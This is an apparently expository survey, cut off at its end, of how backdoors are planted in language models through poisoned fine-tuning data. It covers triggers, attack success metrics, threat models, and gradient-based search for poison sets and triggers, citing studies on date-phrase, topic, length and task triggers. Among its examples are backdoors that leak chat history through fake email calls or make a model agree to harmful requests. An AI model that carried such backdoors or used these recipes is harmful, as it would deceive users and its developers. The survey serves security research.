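# Automated construction of backdoor attacks on fine-tuned language models

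## Backdoors planted through fine-tuning data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on most inputs but misbehaves on those with a property that an attacker chose in advance. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by slipping a few poisoned examples into its fine-tuning data. At first people designed these attacks by hand, choosing both the property and how to construct the examples. Since 2020 researchers have automated parts of this work with gradient methods, learned scorers and other language models.

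### Fine-tuning and its data

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change or specialise its behaviour. Each training example usually pairs a request $x$, such as a question or a text to summarise, with a response $y$ that the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of $y$ (words or fragments of words) become more probable after $x$. The same update rule applies to every pair, whoever wrote it, so an attacker who can add pairs to the dataset can push the model towards responses of their choosing.

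Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common cheaper route. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank $r$ of 16, the thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, against nearly 17 million in $W$. One might hope that so small an update leaves no room for a backdoor. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, checked this on Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, with a backdoor that forces one particular answer in a four-way news classification task. After full fine-tuning the model gave the attacker's answer on 96.88% of triggered inputs. After LoRA it did so on 100%, at ranks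 of 8, 16 and 32 alike.

Developers rarely write all of their own fine-tuning pairs. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, explain that practitioners outsource annotation or download public datasets because of cost. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count over 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, a hub for sharing models and data. An attacker can release a dataset there and promote it, or take paid annotation work.

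### The parts of a backdoor and how to measure one

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor harmless enough to serve as an example. The attacker wants Meta's open-weight model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to refuse ordinary requests when the prompt contains a short phrase giving the current year as 2024, and to answer as usual otherwise.

The date phrase is the *trigger*, the feature of an input that switches the backdoor on. The refusal is the *target behaviour*, what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. Write $\tau(x)$ for a request $x$ with the trigger added and $y_{\text{tgt}}$ for the target response. The *poison set* is the group of poisoned examples that the attacker adds to the clean data $C$:

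$$S = \{(\tau(x_1), y_{\text{tgt}}), \dots, (\tau(x_k), y_{\text{tgt}})\}.$$

The *poison budget* $k$ is the number of poisoned examples the attacker may add. The victim then fine-tunes on $C \cup S$, the clean and poisoned examples together, instead of on $C$ alone. Muhamed and colleagues used only four poisoned examples with 200 clean ones in a quick version of the experiment, and nine with 900 in the full version.

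The usual measure of strength is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of held-out triggered inputs on which the tuned model shows the target behaviour. With $T$ for the set of held-out requests and $f_S$ for the model after fine-tuning on the poisoned data,

$$\text{ASR}(S) = \frac{\text{number of requests } x \text{ in } T \text{ for which } f_S \text{ answers } \tau(x) \text{ with } y_{\text{tgt}}}{\text{number of requests in } T}.$$

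For the date phrase, an evaluator generates a response to each triggered request and counts the refusals. The evaluator also needs a clean model's rate for comparison, since it can be well above zero. In Wen and colleagues' news task, a clean model picked the attacker's class 25% of the time because that class was one of four possible answers.

A success rate is also a blunt instrument. Muhamed and colleagues found that 82% of randomly chosen poison sets for the date-phrase backdoor scored exactly 0%, although some of those sets had presumably moved the model further towards refusing than others had. They therefore also track the *triggered loss*, a continuous measure of how unlikely the tuned model finds the target behaviour on triggered inputs. It is the average cross-entropy of the target response over a set $V$ of triggered validation prompts. For a target response of $n$ tokens $y_1,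 \dots, y_n$,

$$L_{\text{trig}}(S) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_S\left(y_j \mid \tau(x), y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\right),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability under the tuned model. Lower means a stronger backdoor. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of roughly one half for each successive token of the refusal, so the model is close to refusing even if it does not yet do so in practice.

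The definition also requires normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, which neither number measures. The *false-trigger rate* is the share of untriggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears anyway; it stayed below 5% in the main experiments of Muhamed and colleagues. *Clean utility* is the quality of the model's work on ordinary inputs, measured by accuracy for a classifier and by benchmarks or quality ratings for a general assistant. Clean utility can fall even when the false-trigger rate is low. For example, a model might never refuse wrongly but still write worse summaries than before.

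The false-trigger rate depends heavily on which untriggered inputs are tested. A model that refused at the mention of any year would show no false triggers on requests that mention no year. Yan and colleagues therefore write what they call contrast instructions, which are requests of the same type as the triggered ones but on a different subject. These are a harder and more informative test than a random sample of everyday prompts.

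### Three design choices

To create a backdoor, an attacker must choose the trigger, the content of the poisoned examples, and which examples enter the poison set. In the date-phrase case, the trigger is the phrase, and each poisoned example is an ordinary instruction with the phrase added and the answer replaced by a stock refusal. The attacker must still choose which instructions to poison. Muhamed and colleagues had a *candidate pool* (the examples from which an attacker chooses a poison set) of 900 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and needed only a handful.

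That last choice can greatly change the success rate, though it is easy to overlook because the candidates look interchangeable. Across three backdoors on the same model, with everything else fixed, Muhamed and colleagues measured success rates from 3% to 80% depending on which candidates they included.

Most later work starts from a design for image classifiers that predates today's chatbots. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of American street signs that read stop signs as speed limits when they carried a particular sticker. In one version the trigger was a yellow Post-it note, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. A person chooses the trigger for convenience, and the poisoned examples are made mechanically by adding the trigger to clean examples and changing their labels. Attacks in this style generally choose which examples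 to poison at random, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as still the typical practice in evaluations. The date-phrase backdoor essentially applies the BadNets design to text.

Virtual prompt injection, the attack of Yan and colleagues, keeps the human designer but changes what the designer specifies. The attacker describes a trigger scenario in words, such as discussion of a given politician, and writes a "virtual prompt" $p$, an instruction the model should follow in that scenario although no user ever typed it. If $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of requests that fit the scenario and $x \oplus p$ is a request with the virtual prompt attached, the attacker wants a model $M$ with

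$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t,\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To produce the poisoned examples, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT generate varied requests that fit the scenario. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered each request with the virtual prompt attached to it. The researchers then removed the virtual prompt and paired each original request with its slanted answer. A model trained on enough of these pairs learns to answer such requests as if the virtual prompt were attached.

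In one experiment, the virtual prompt was an instruction to express subtly negative sentiment about Joe Biden. The victim model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. With 520 poisoned pairs, 1% of the data, the share of negative answers to questions about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%. The share still reached 40% with 52 poisoned pairs and 26% with 26 pairs.

Training on the same on-topic requests with honest answers left the rate at 0.5%, so the effect came from the slanted answers rather than from exposure to the topic. AutoPoison, a rival method that attaches slanted answers to randomly sampled Alpaca requests, reached only 10.5%. This suggests that the choice of requests to poison matters a good deal, though the comparison is a little unfair to AutoPoison, whose designers wanted to shift the model's behaviour on all inputs. Virtual prompt injection makes no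 further selection among the on-topic requests, and no step in its pipeline ranks the generated pairs.

Both designs count as *hand-designed backdoors*, meaning that a person chose the trigger and the data recipe, usually sampling the poisoned examples at random. Virtual prompt injection still qualifies even though a language model wrote the text, because the model made none of the design decisions. In AutoBackdoor, a later system, a language-model agent generates the trigger as well as the text.

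### Who plants the backdoor

Wen and colleagues complain that papers on backdoors are often vague about who does what. They distinguish three parties: a data provider, a model owner who trains and deploys the model, and the end users. The attacker's position in this chain can vary, and it determines which of the design choices are hard.

A contributor supplies a small part of someone else's fine-tuning data, but cannot change the clean examples, the model or the training procedure, and may not know exactly how the victim will train. The poison budget matters most here, because the attacker has to get every extra example into the victim's dataset. For the backdoor to fire after deployment, either the attacker or an accomplice must send inputs containing the trigger, or the trigger must be something that innocent users will supply themselves. The date phrase suits an accomplice, whereas ordinary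 users will ask about a well-known politician anyway.

In this attack, the attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service who uploads a dataset to a provider, which runs the training and returns access to the tuned model. The attacker writes the whole dataset, including the clean examples, but never sees the weights. Muhamed and colleagues planted the date-phrase backdoor this way in Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, using two poisoned examples and 200 clean ones. In 2023, Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to steer GPT-3.5 Turbo against Biden. Its answers were negative 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. The people at risk are those who later use the tuned model without knowing its history.

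Gu and colleagues described the case in which a publisher trains a model privately and releases it in an online repository, where users download and adapt it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the release of LoRA adapters, small sets of trained matrices that users download and merge into a model they already have. A publisher can rewrite the training procedure or edit the weights directly, so the size of the poison set hardly matters. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning to distinguish it from data poisoning.

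The publisher may struggle to make the backdoor persist, because the downloader may fine-tune the model again on clean data. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American street-sign model on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, a backdoor that Wen and colleagues planted still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

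These positions are separate from the attacker's level of access while preparing the attack. *White-box access* means access to the victim model's weights, gradients and activations. *Oracle-only access* means the ability to fine-tune and test the model without seeing its internals, which is what a customer of a tuning service has. A contributor might have white-box access, if the victim is known to build on an open-weight model, or might have neither kind.

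### Cases that strain the definition

The date phrase is a simple trigger, a fixed string that someone inserts and that is absent from most requests. Gu and colleagues define triggers more broadly, using a function $\mathcal{P}$ that assigns 1 to inputs with any property the attacker chooses and 0 to all others. Li and colleagues, who study language models, take a similar view and treat triggers as conditional patterns. They call an attack a triggered backdoor if input conditions control the abnormal behaviour and the model stays relatively normal otherwise, and drift if the change spreads over inputs in general. For example, a model that refused a tenth of all requests after fine-tuning, whether or not they contained the date phrase, would have drifted.

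Yan and colleagues hesitate to call virtual prompt injection a "backdoor". They write that it is, strictly speaking, a targeted poisoning attack, because its trigger is part of the core meaning of the request. For example, the trigger can be the topic of Joe Biden, so a question about him needs no added text to activate the attack. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, meaning that the attacker leaves the input unchanged and expects the behaviour on inputs that already belong to the chosen class.

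A topic trigger of this kind counts as a backdoor because the behaviour is conditional, as the results on the contrast instructions show. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues trained the model to insert a harmless print statement into any Python code it wrote. The statement appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems. A topic trigger is hard for the attacker to hide, since any tester who asks about the topic will set it off.

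Wen and colleagues built a backdoor that activates when the input contains a certain number of tokens, whatever the tokens are. The condition can be a minimum length, a range or an exact count. Across models from several families, success rates were above 96% for all three conditions, and on the news task 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. Clean accuracy barely changed on two of the three classification tasks, but it fell by about 5.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

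This works because the attention mechanism in transformers does not register word order by itself, so the model receives each token's position along with the token. To confirm that the backdoor relies on these positions, Wen and colleagues took a model with a threshold of 90 tokens and fed it inputs of only 30 to 60 tokens, while altering the position numbers. Adding a constant to every position had no effect, and the attacker's label appeared in 24.2% of cases, about its natural frequency. Doubling the spacing between positions raised that to 81.7%, and tripling it to 100%. Padding the input with tokens that the attention mechanism ignores also had no effect. The backdoor therefore responds to the spread of relative positions among the tokens that the model attends to.

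Wen and colleagues present their attack as a challenge to the standard formulation, in which the attacker inserts the trigger by modifying the content of an input. The attack does break that formulation, but it still counts as a backdoor under the 2017 definition, with $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ when $x$ is long enough. Inputs a token or so away from the target length sometimes trigger the backdoor, so the false-trigger rate rises near the boundary. Adding benign examples of nearly the right length sharpens the boundary but somewhat lowers the success rate at the target length.

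A user can also set off a length trigger without any input from the attacker, because conversations naturally get longer. In one demonstration reported by Help Net Security, a model issued fake email calls containing the chat history in 75% of trials once the conversation passed 700 tokens. Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and its reliability depends on the model and on how the application handles tool calls.

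In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) use a whole task as the trigger. They train a model to include a chosen item, such as a country or a year, whenever it does that task, such as writing a poem from a title. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and tested 12 models. On the poem task, the item appeared in 38.8% of outputs, averaged over models and configurations, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. On unrelated tasks, it appeared in 0.47% of outputs. Repeating the item five times in each poisoned example roughly doubled the success rate compared with mentioning it once, while asking for longer outputs lowered it.

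Sun and colleagues say that this is not a backdoor because it has no explicit trigger pattern, but that reason is weak. Under Gu and colleagues' definition, "asks for a poem" is as good a property as any other, and it seems to qualify under Li and colleagues' rule too. It is also hard to see how "asks for a poem" differs in kind from "asks for Python code".

A better reason for keeping the poem case apart is that a backdoor is supposed to survive inspection of the task it corrupts. Gu and colleagues assumed from the start that the user tests the model on held-out data and rejects it if the results are poor. The date-phrase model passes such a test because it answers ordinary requests properly until the phrase appears. A model with a topic trigger mostly passes, because only a small share of requests concern the one politician who triggers it. But someone who tunes a model to write poems and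 then reads a few of them will soon notice the inserted country, because the model no longer writes poems normally. This is more accurately called targeted poisoning. The difference is one of degree, though. If the same poisoned model served as a general assistant and poems were a tiny share of its requests, it would behave much like a backdoored one.

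## Construction as a search problem, and search by gradients

To automate the choice of a poison set or trigger, an attacker needs a precise criterion for comparing options.

### The two-level problem

The attacker controls some data but cares about the behaviour of a model, and the victim's training run stands between the two. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, express this as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

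$$\min_{S}\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(D_{\text{adv}};\,\theta^*(S)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(S) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(C \cup S;\,\theta).$$

The second expression describes the victim, who does not know about the attack. $\theta$ stands for all the weights that training can change, and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss over the clean examples $C$ and the poison set $S$ together. The $\arg\min$ gives the weights that make this loss smallest, written $\theta^*(S)$ because they depend on $S$.

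The first expression is the attacker's objective. $D_{\text{adv}}$ is a small set of examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, such as requests containing the date phrase paired with refusals, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how badly the trained model fits them. For the date-phrase backdoor this is the triggered loss, so minimising it over $S$ means finding the poison set that makes the model most likely to refuse those requests. $S$ ranges over the sets the attacker can submit, which could be any $k$ examples from a candidate pool, or any $k$ texts if the attacker also writes them.

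The formula simplifies in two ways. It has no term for normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, but the clean examples usually produce that behaviour anyway, because the victim still minimises the loss on them. It also assumes that training reaches an exact minimum. Real fine-tuning stops after a limited number of steps, and its result depends on the order of the examples and other random choices that the attacker cannot see, so a useful poison set has to work across many possible runs.

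In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) trace the use of this formulation to 2012 attacks on support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier. The training loss of such a model has a single lowest point, and calculus gives a formula for how that point moves when a training example changes. The loss of a neural network lacks this simple shape, and Huang and colleagues consider the exact problem intractable for deep networks.

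### Why exhaustive search fails

The most direct way to judge a poison set is to fine-tune a model on it, as the victim will, and test the result. Muhamed and colleagues call one such complete run an *oracle query*. The *oracle budget*, $B$, is the number of oracle queries the attacker can make.

An attacker with an unlimited budget could query every possible poison set and keep the best. In the quick version of the date-phrase experiment, the attacker chooses 4 examples from a pool of 900. The number of possible sets is

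$$\binom{900}{4} = \frac{900 \times 899 \times 898 \times 897}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{10}.$$

Each query took Muhamed and colleagues about three minutes on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Trying all 27 billion sets would take about 155,000 years on one GPU, or 155 years on a thousand. The full version requires choosing 9 examples, which gives about $10^{21}$ possible sets, and each query takes 40 minutes.

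Muhamed and colleagues consider 500 to 3,000 queries a practical budget and estimate the cloud cost at roughly $75 to $150. With 1,500 queries, an attacker can test about one in 18 million of the possible sets. Random sampling can still work because the attacker needs only a good set, not the best one, and 1,500 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one set from the top 0.2%. For the date-phrase backdoor, the best of 1,500 random sets, judged by triggered loss, had a 39% success rate, compared with 4% for the average random set.

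A greedy search tests every candidate as the first example, keeps the best one, tests every remaining candidate as the second, and so on. For the quick experiment, this took about 3,600 queries, or roughly a week on one GPU. The resulting set reached 76%, which shows that random search was missing much stronger sets. At full scale, the same procedure would need 8,100 queries of 40 minutes each, or 225 days.

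So far, the attacker has only chosen among existing examples. An attacker who also writes the examples has a much larger space to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of just 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. To search this space, the attacker needs some indication of which changes will help before using a query to test them.

### Following the gradient back to the data

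A gradient supplies that indication. It lists how quickly a loss would rise or fall if one nudged each of the numbers it depends on, and a single backward pass through a network computes the whole list at once. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights. The attacker wants the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the poisoned data, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

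$$\frac{dL_{\text{adv}}}{dS} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta} \cdot \frac{d\theta^*(S)}{dS}.$$

The first factor, the effect of the weights on the target behaviour, takes one backward pass to compute. The second is the effect of a small change in the poison on the trained weights, and computing it exactly requires differentiating through the entire training run.

The usual shortcut is to pretend that training lasts for only a step or two. Starting from some weights $\theta$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

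$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(C \cup S;\, \theta).$$

The attacker then asks how $L_{\text{adv}}$ at the new weights $\theta'$ depends on a poisoned input $x$ with label $y$. Write $\ell$ for the training loss on that one example, and let $g = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta')$. Holding $g$ fixed, and leaving out a positive constant, the answer is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{adv}}(\theta') \;\propto\; -\nabla_x \big[\, g \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x, y;\, \theta) \,\big].$$

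The bracket is a dot product between two gradients. It is large when a training step on the poisoned example moves the weights in the same direction as a training step on the target behaviour. The attacker lowers the adversarial loss by changing $x$ to increase this dot product. Training on the poisoned example then teaches the model the target behaviour, even if the example looks nothing like an instance of it. The calculation involves a derivative of a derivative, hence the term "second-order gradients" in papers in this area.

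The shortcut describes training accurately only near the weights $\theta$ where the attacker computed it. Fine-tuning moves the weights away from that point, so a change that helps at the first step may do nothing at the thousandth.

### MetaPoison and Witches' Brew

Researchers first made this approach work on deep networks for image classification. Huang and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of some dog photographs in the training set, leaving the labels correct, so that a classifier would mistake one particular photograph of a bird for a dog. The attack leaves the bird photograph unchanged, so it is targeted poisoning of a single input rather than a triggered backdoor, but the optimisation problem is the same.

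Earlier attempts simulated 60 to 200 training steps for deep networks, without success, whereas Huang and colleagues simulated only two. They argue that most of the useful signal comes from the first few steps, and that longer simulations accumulate numerical error and fit the poison too closely to one training run. Simulating only one model also caused this overfitting, so they averaged over 24 models at different stages of training and restarted each from fresh random weights when it finished.

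On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Huang and colleagues crafted 500 poisoned images in about six GPU-hours. The attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes, when the victim trained a network from scratch with 1% of its data poisoned. About 25 poisoned images among 50,000 were enough for the attack to succeed in every case when the victim fine-tuned a network whose starting weights the attacker knew.

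Averaging over two dozen models is expensive. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, drop the simulated steps and work with the agreement between gradients directly. They take one ordinary trained model with weights $\theta$ and compute $g$, the gradient that would teach it to give the target image the wrong label. They then adjust small perturbations $\Delta_i$ to the poisoned images $x_i$ to minimise

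$$1 - \frac{g \cdot p(\Delta)}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert p(\Delta)\rVert}, \qquad p(\Delta) = \sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression is zero when the poisoned images together move the weights in exactly the direction the attacker wants. Each update needs only the poisoned images, not the whole dataset.

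This made it feasible to attack ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU-days to do so, compared with less than four GPU-hours for their method. With 0.05% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a newly trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier.

They also prove that if the two gradients stay aligned throughout training and the victim's steps are small enough, every step of ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. However, the attacker optimises the alignment at only one set of weights, so whether it holds at other weights has to be tested by experiment. In the run that Geiping and colleagues plotted, the alignment stayed positive to the end.

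### From pixels to tokens

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and still have a valid image, which is a slightly better poison if the gradient was right. Hundreds of these steps add up to a large effect. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because tokens are discrete. A language model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and the gradient with respect to that vector is easy to compute. But a step along the gradient almost never lands on the embedding of an actual token.

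Wallace and colleagues use the gradient to rank replacements instead. For the token at position $i$ in a poisoned example, they score every vocabulary token with embedding $\mathbf{e}'$ by

$$\mathbf{e}'^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} L_{\text{adv}}(D_{\text{adv}};\, \theta').$$

A low score predicts that the swap will reduce the adversarial loss. This prediction is often wrong because it assumes the loss changes linearly between two embeddings, which can be far apart. Wallace and colleagues therefore take only the 50 best-scoring tokens at each position, compute the actual one-step loss for each, make the best swap, and repeat. An image attack can improve every pixel in one update, whereas this search changes one token at a time and has to check each change.

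The study's aim was to poison a model with examples that never mention the trigger. A victim who notices that a model behaves oddly about some film might search the training data for the film's title, but would not find these examples. Each one starts as a sentence that contains the trigger phrase, paired with the label the attacker wants. The search then replaces tokens until none from the phrase remain.

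The main experiment used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, fine-tuned on 67,439 training examples to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One trigger was the title of a James Bond film. Wallace and colleagues inserted the title into 100 negative sentences and counted how many the model classified as positive. With 50 optimised examples, the success rate was 49%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

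They also ran two experiments on text generation. In one, they fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negatively about the iPhone. With 150 optimised examples, nearly 20% of its outputs were negative. In the other, they trained a translation model from scratch to turn the German for "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". This worked more than 40% of the time with 150 poisoned examples, some of them repeats, after the researchers relaxed the rule to allow the word "coffee".

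Wallace and colleagues compared these results with a hand-made version, in which the poisoned examples contain the trigger phrase. For film reviews, 50 such examples gave a success rate of 100% for all three triggers tested. For translation, a little over 30 were enough for 100%. The examples optimised by gradient search concealed the trigger but were considerably less effective in both cases.

The poisoned examples were only partly concealed. The optimised sentences are often not fluent English, so Wallace and colleagues ranked the training data by how improbable each example was under another language model. Checking the top 9% uncovered only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, because many genuine film reviews are also oddly written. Ranking by similarity to the misclassified test sentences uncovered 42, but the defender would have to know the trigger already and read 1,555 examples. Stopping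 the training early also weakened the simple version of the attack, but reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Learning the trigger

Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, apply a similar token search to the trigger and leave the rest of the recipe simple. They look for a token or two, $\delta$, which they can append to any input to push the model towards a target response $y_T$:

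$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M(I;\, x_i + \delta),\; y_T\big).$$

$M$ is the model, $I$ is the task instruction and the $x_i$ are sample inputs. In each round the researchers use the gradient to find promising replacements, test a random subset of them by running the model, and keep the best. They then add the finished trigger to 40 training examples, about 1% of the data, and fine-tune the model.

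Qiang and colleagues optimise the trigger against the model before any poisoning, so their formula contains no $\theta^*(S)$ and they avoid the two-level problem. In effect, they find an input that already tends to fool the model and use the poisoned examples to strengthen that tendency. This takes much less computation than simulating training, but the search does not account for how easily the model will learn the trigger. It also means that some of the measured effect may come from the trigger alone.

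They tested four models on three classification datasets, against several triggers that other researchers had designed. One of these was a fixed, meaningless two-letter string. The attacker wants every review that contains the trigger to come out as positive, so low accuracy on negative reviews means a strong attack:

| Model | Accuracy on negative reviews after clean tuning | With the fixed two-letter trigger | With the learned trigger |
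|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | 96.5% | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA2-13b | 96.1% | 17.3% | 2.9% |
| Flan-T5-3b | 94.5% | 97.6% | 8.0% |
| Flan-T5-11b | 96.1% | 96.1% | 7.5% |

The learned trigger worked far better on the two Flan-T5 models, where 40 examples of the fixed string had no effect, but the fixed string worked better on LLaMA2-7b. Qiang and colleagues write that their attack causes the largest performance drops, but in their results it does so in only 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

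Their summary measure also somewhat overstates the learned trigger's success. It is the relative fall in average accuracy over positive and negative reviews, so any loss of accuracy counts as success. On Flan-T5-11b the learned trigger scored 54.6%. A perfect backdoor, which called every triggered review positive, would score only about 48.5%, because it would get all the positive reviews right. The learned trigger scored higher because it also lowered accuracy on positive reviews, from 98.0% to 80.6%, and those added errors were disruption rather than the target behaviour.

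How well a trigger works varies a great deal between models, and a search can find a trigger that works where an arbitrarily chosen one fails.

### Exact gradients through a whole training run

Both language studies avoid the hard-to-compute factor $d\theta^*(S)/dS$, one by simulating a single training step and the other by ignoring training. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute it exactly. They treat training as a program that takes the data and returns a model after a fixed number of steps, rather than as an idealised minimum. Each step is differentiable, so the whole program is too. They call the gradient of the final model's performance with respect to the training setup a *metagradient*.

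The obstacle is memory, because the chain rule works backwards from the last training step to the first and requires the model's state at every step. Storing all these states is impractical for a large model. Engstrom and colleagues save a few and recreate the others when needed by rerunning training from the nearest saved state. Rerunning gives identical results as long as they fix every random choice. If the method splits training into $b$ segments at each level, a run of $T$ steps requires about $b\log_b T$ stored states and the equivalent of $1 + \log_b T$ training runs. For 1,000 steps and $b = 10$, that is around 30 stored states instead of 1,000, and four runs instead of one. Differentiating through a backward pass adds two to three times the computation of the pass itself.

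Even when computed exactly, the metagradient was often infinite or gave no useful direction, because in ordinary training a tiny change to the data can alter the final model erratically. Engstrom and colleagues had to change the training procedure so that the final model varied smoothly with the data, for example by moving some layers and shrinking the network's final output. The smoother versions lost little accuracy.

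Engstrom and colleagues then poisoned CIFAR-10 by using the metagradient to adjust the pixels of 1,000 of the 40,000 training images. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same constraints. This attack has no trigger and makes the classifier worse in general. They consider this harder than planting a backdoor because the damage has to extend to all kinds of inputs.

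Their language experiment was benign, but it is closer to choosing a poison set. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B on data selected from 270,679 instruction examples. Because choosing examples is a discrete decision, they gave each one a continuous weight and computed the metagradient with respect to the weights. This estimates whether one more copy of an example would help or hurt. Compared with training on everything, the selected data raised accuracy by 1.5 points on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and by 1.3 points on MMLU.

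The method avoids the problem of discrete text by leaving the text unchanged and adjusting only how often each example appears. In principle, an attacker could replace the benchmark loss with the triggered loss, though Engstrom and colleagues did not try this. They saw signs of overfitting, with more than 250,000 adjustable weights and only a handful of samples to evaluate them on. An attacker with a small $D_{\text{adv}}$ would face the same difficulty.

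More recently, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) optimised the text of poisoned fine-tuning examples, though only as a side experiment. They started from a chosen poison set for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and edited one example token by token, keeping a replacement only if it raised a proxy score, an estimate of the example's influence on the triggered loss. The success rate of the date-phrase backdoor rose from 38% to 69%. For two other backdoors, which make the model output a destructive command or agree to harmful requests, it stayed between 9% and 13%, even though the proxy score could roughly double. These failures occurred because the estimate did not match the real outcome of training, and better access would not have fixed that, since Muhamed and colleagues already had white-box access to the victim model.

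### When the attacker lacks the victim's gradients

All of these methods need gradients from the victim's model or a similar one. Fine-tuning makes such gradients easier to get than training from scratch, because a contributor who correctly guesses the victim's open-weight base model knows the exact starting weights. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge helps a lot, since 25 poisoned images were enough when they knew the starting weights, and 500 gave a less reliable attack when they did not.

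Details of training can still weaken the attack. Many developers randomly crop and flip their training images, and when the victim did this, the success rate of Geiping and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 dropped from 100% to 32.5%. It recovered to 91.25% once they applied the same random changes while crafting the poison. When Engstrom and colleagues inserted their poisoned images into an ordinary training procedure, without the smoothing they had relied on, the attack reduced accuracy by 10 points instead of about 14. The attacks still work despite mismatches of this size, particularly if the attacker anticipates them.

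An unfamiliar architecture is a bigger obstacle. Geiping and colleagues crafted poison on a ResNet-18 and tested it on other networks under a stricter limit on the size of the changes. It worked 45% of the time on another ResNet-18, 36% on the similar MobileNet-V2 and 8% on the older VGG11. Crafting the poison on a mixture of all three raised the figure for VGG11 to 35%, but using a mixture only helps an attacker who can list the likely architectures in advance.

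Both image studies also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on uploaded data and reveals nothing about the model. Huang and colleagues succeeded more than 15% of the time after poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. Geiping and colleagues, using ImageNet, got the wrong label into the model's top five guesses in all five runs, but into first place in only one. Poisoned data built with gradients from a substitute model can therefore sometimes work on a hidden model, but much less reliably.

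There is less evidence for language models. Wallace and colleagues never used the victim's own weights. They averaged over several clean models, trained with different random seeds and stopped at different points, and tested on new ones. But the architecture was always the same, and they acknowledge that a real attack would need some knowledge of the victim's data and model. Qiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the victim model for losses and gradients. The trigger they learned on LLaMA2-7b worked even better on LLaMA2-13b, but the two models belong to the same family and share a vocabulary.

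An attacker with oracle-only access cannot take gradients from the victim model. For their attack on Kimi-K2.5, Muhamed and colleagues instead made 200 oracle queries and used the results to train a set scorer, a model that predicts the strength of a whole poison set.

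## Scoring poisoned examples one at a time

Choosing a poison set is hard because the attacker has to choose all $k$ examples jointly. If each example added a fixed amount to attack success, whatever else was in the set, the attacker could estimate 900 contributions and take the top $k$ instead of comparing 27 billion sets. Muhamed and colleagues call this *pointwise scoring*. The attacker estimates a set's strength by adding up its members' scores, then uses a few oracle queries to test the sets with the highest sums.

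### An early score for instruction tuning

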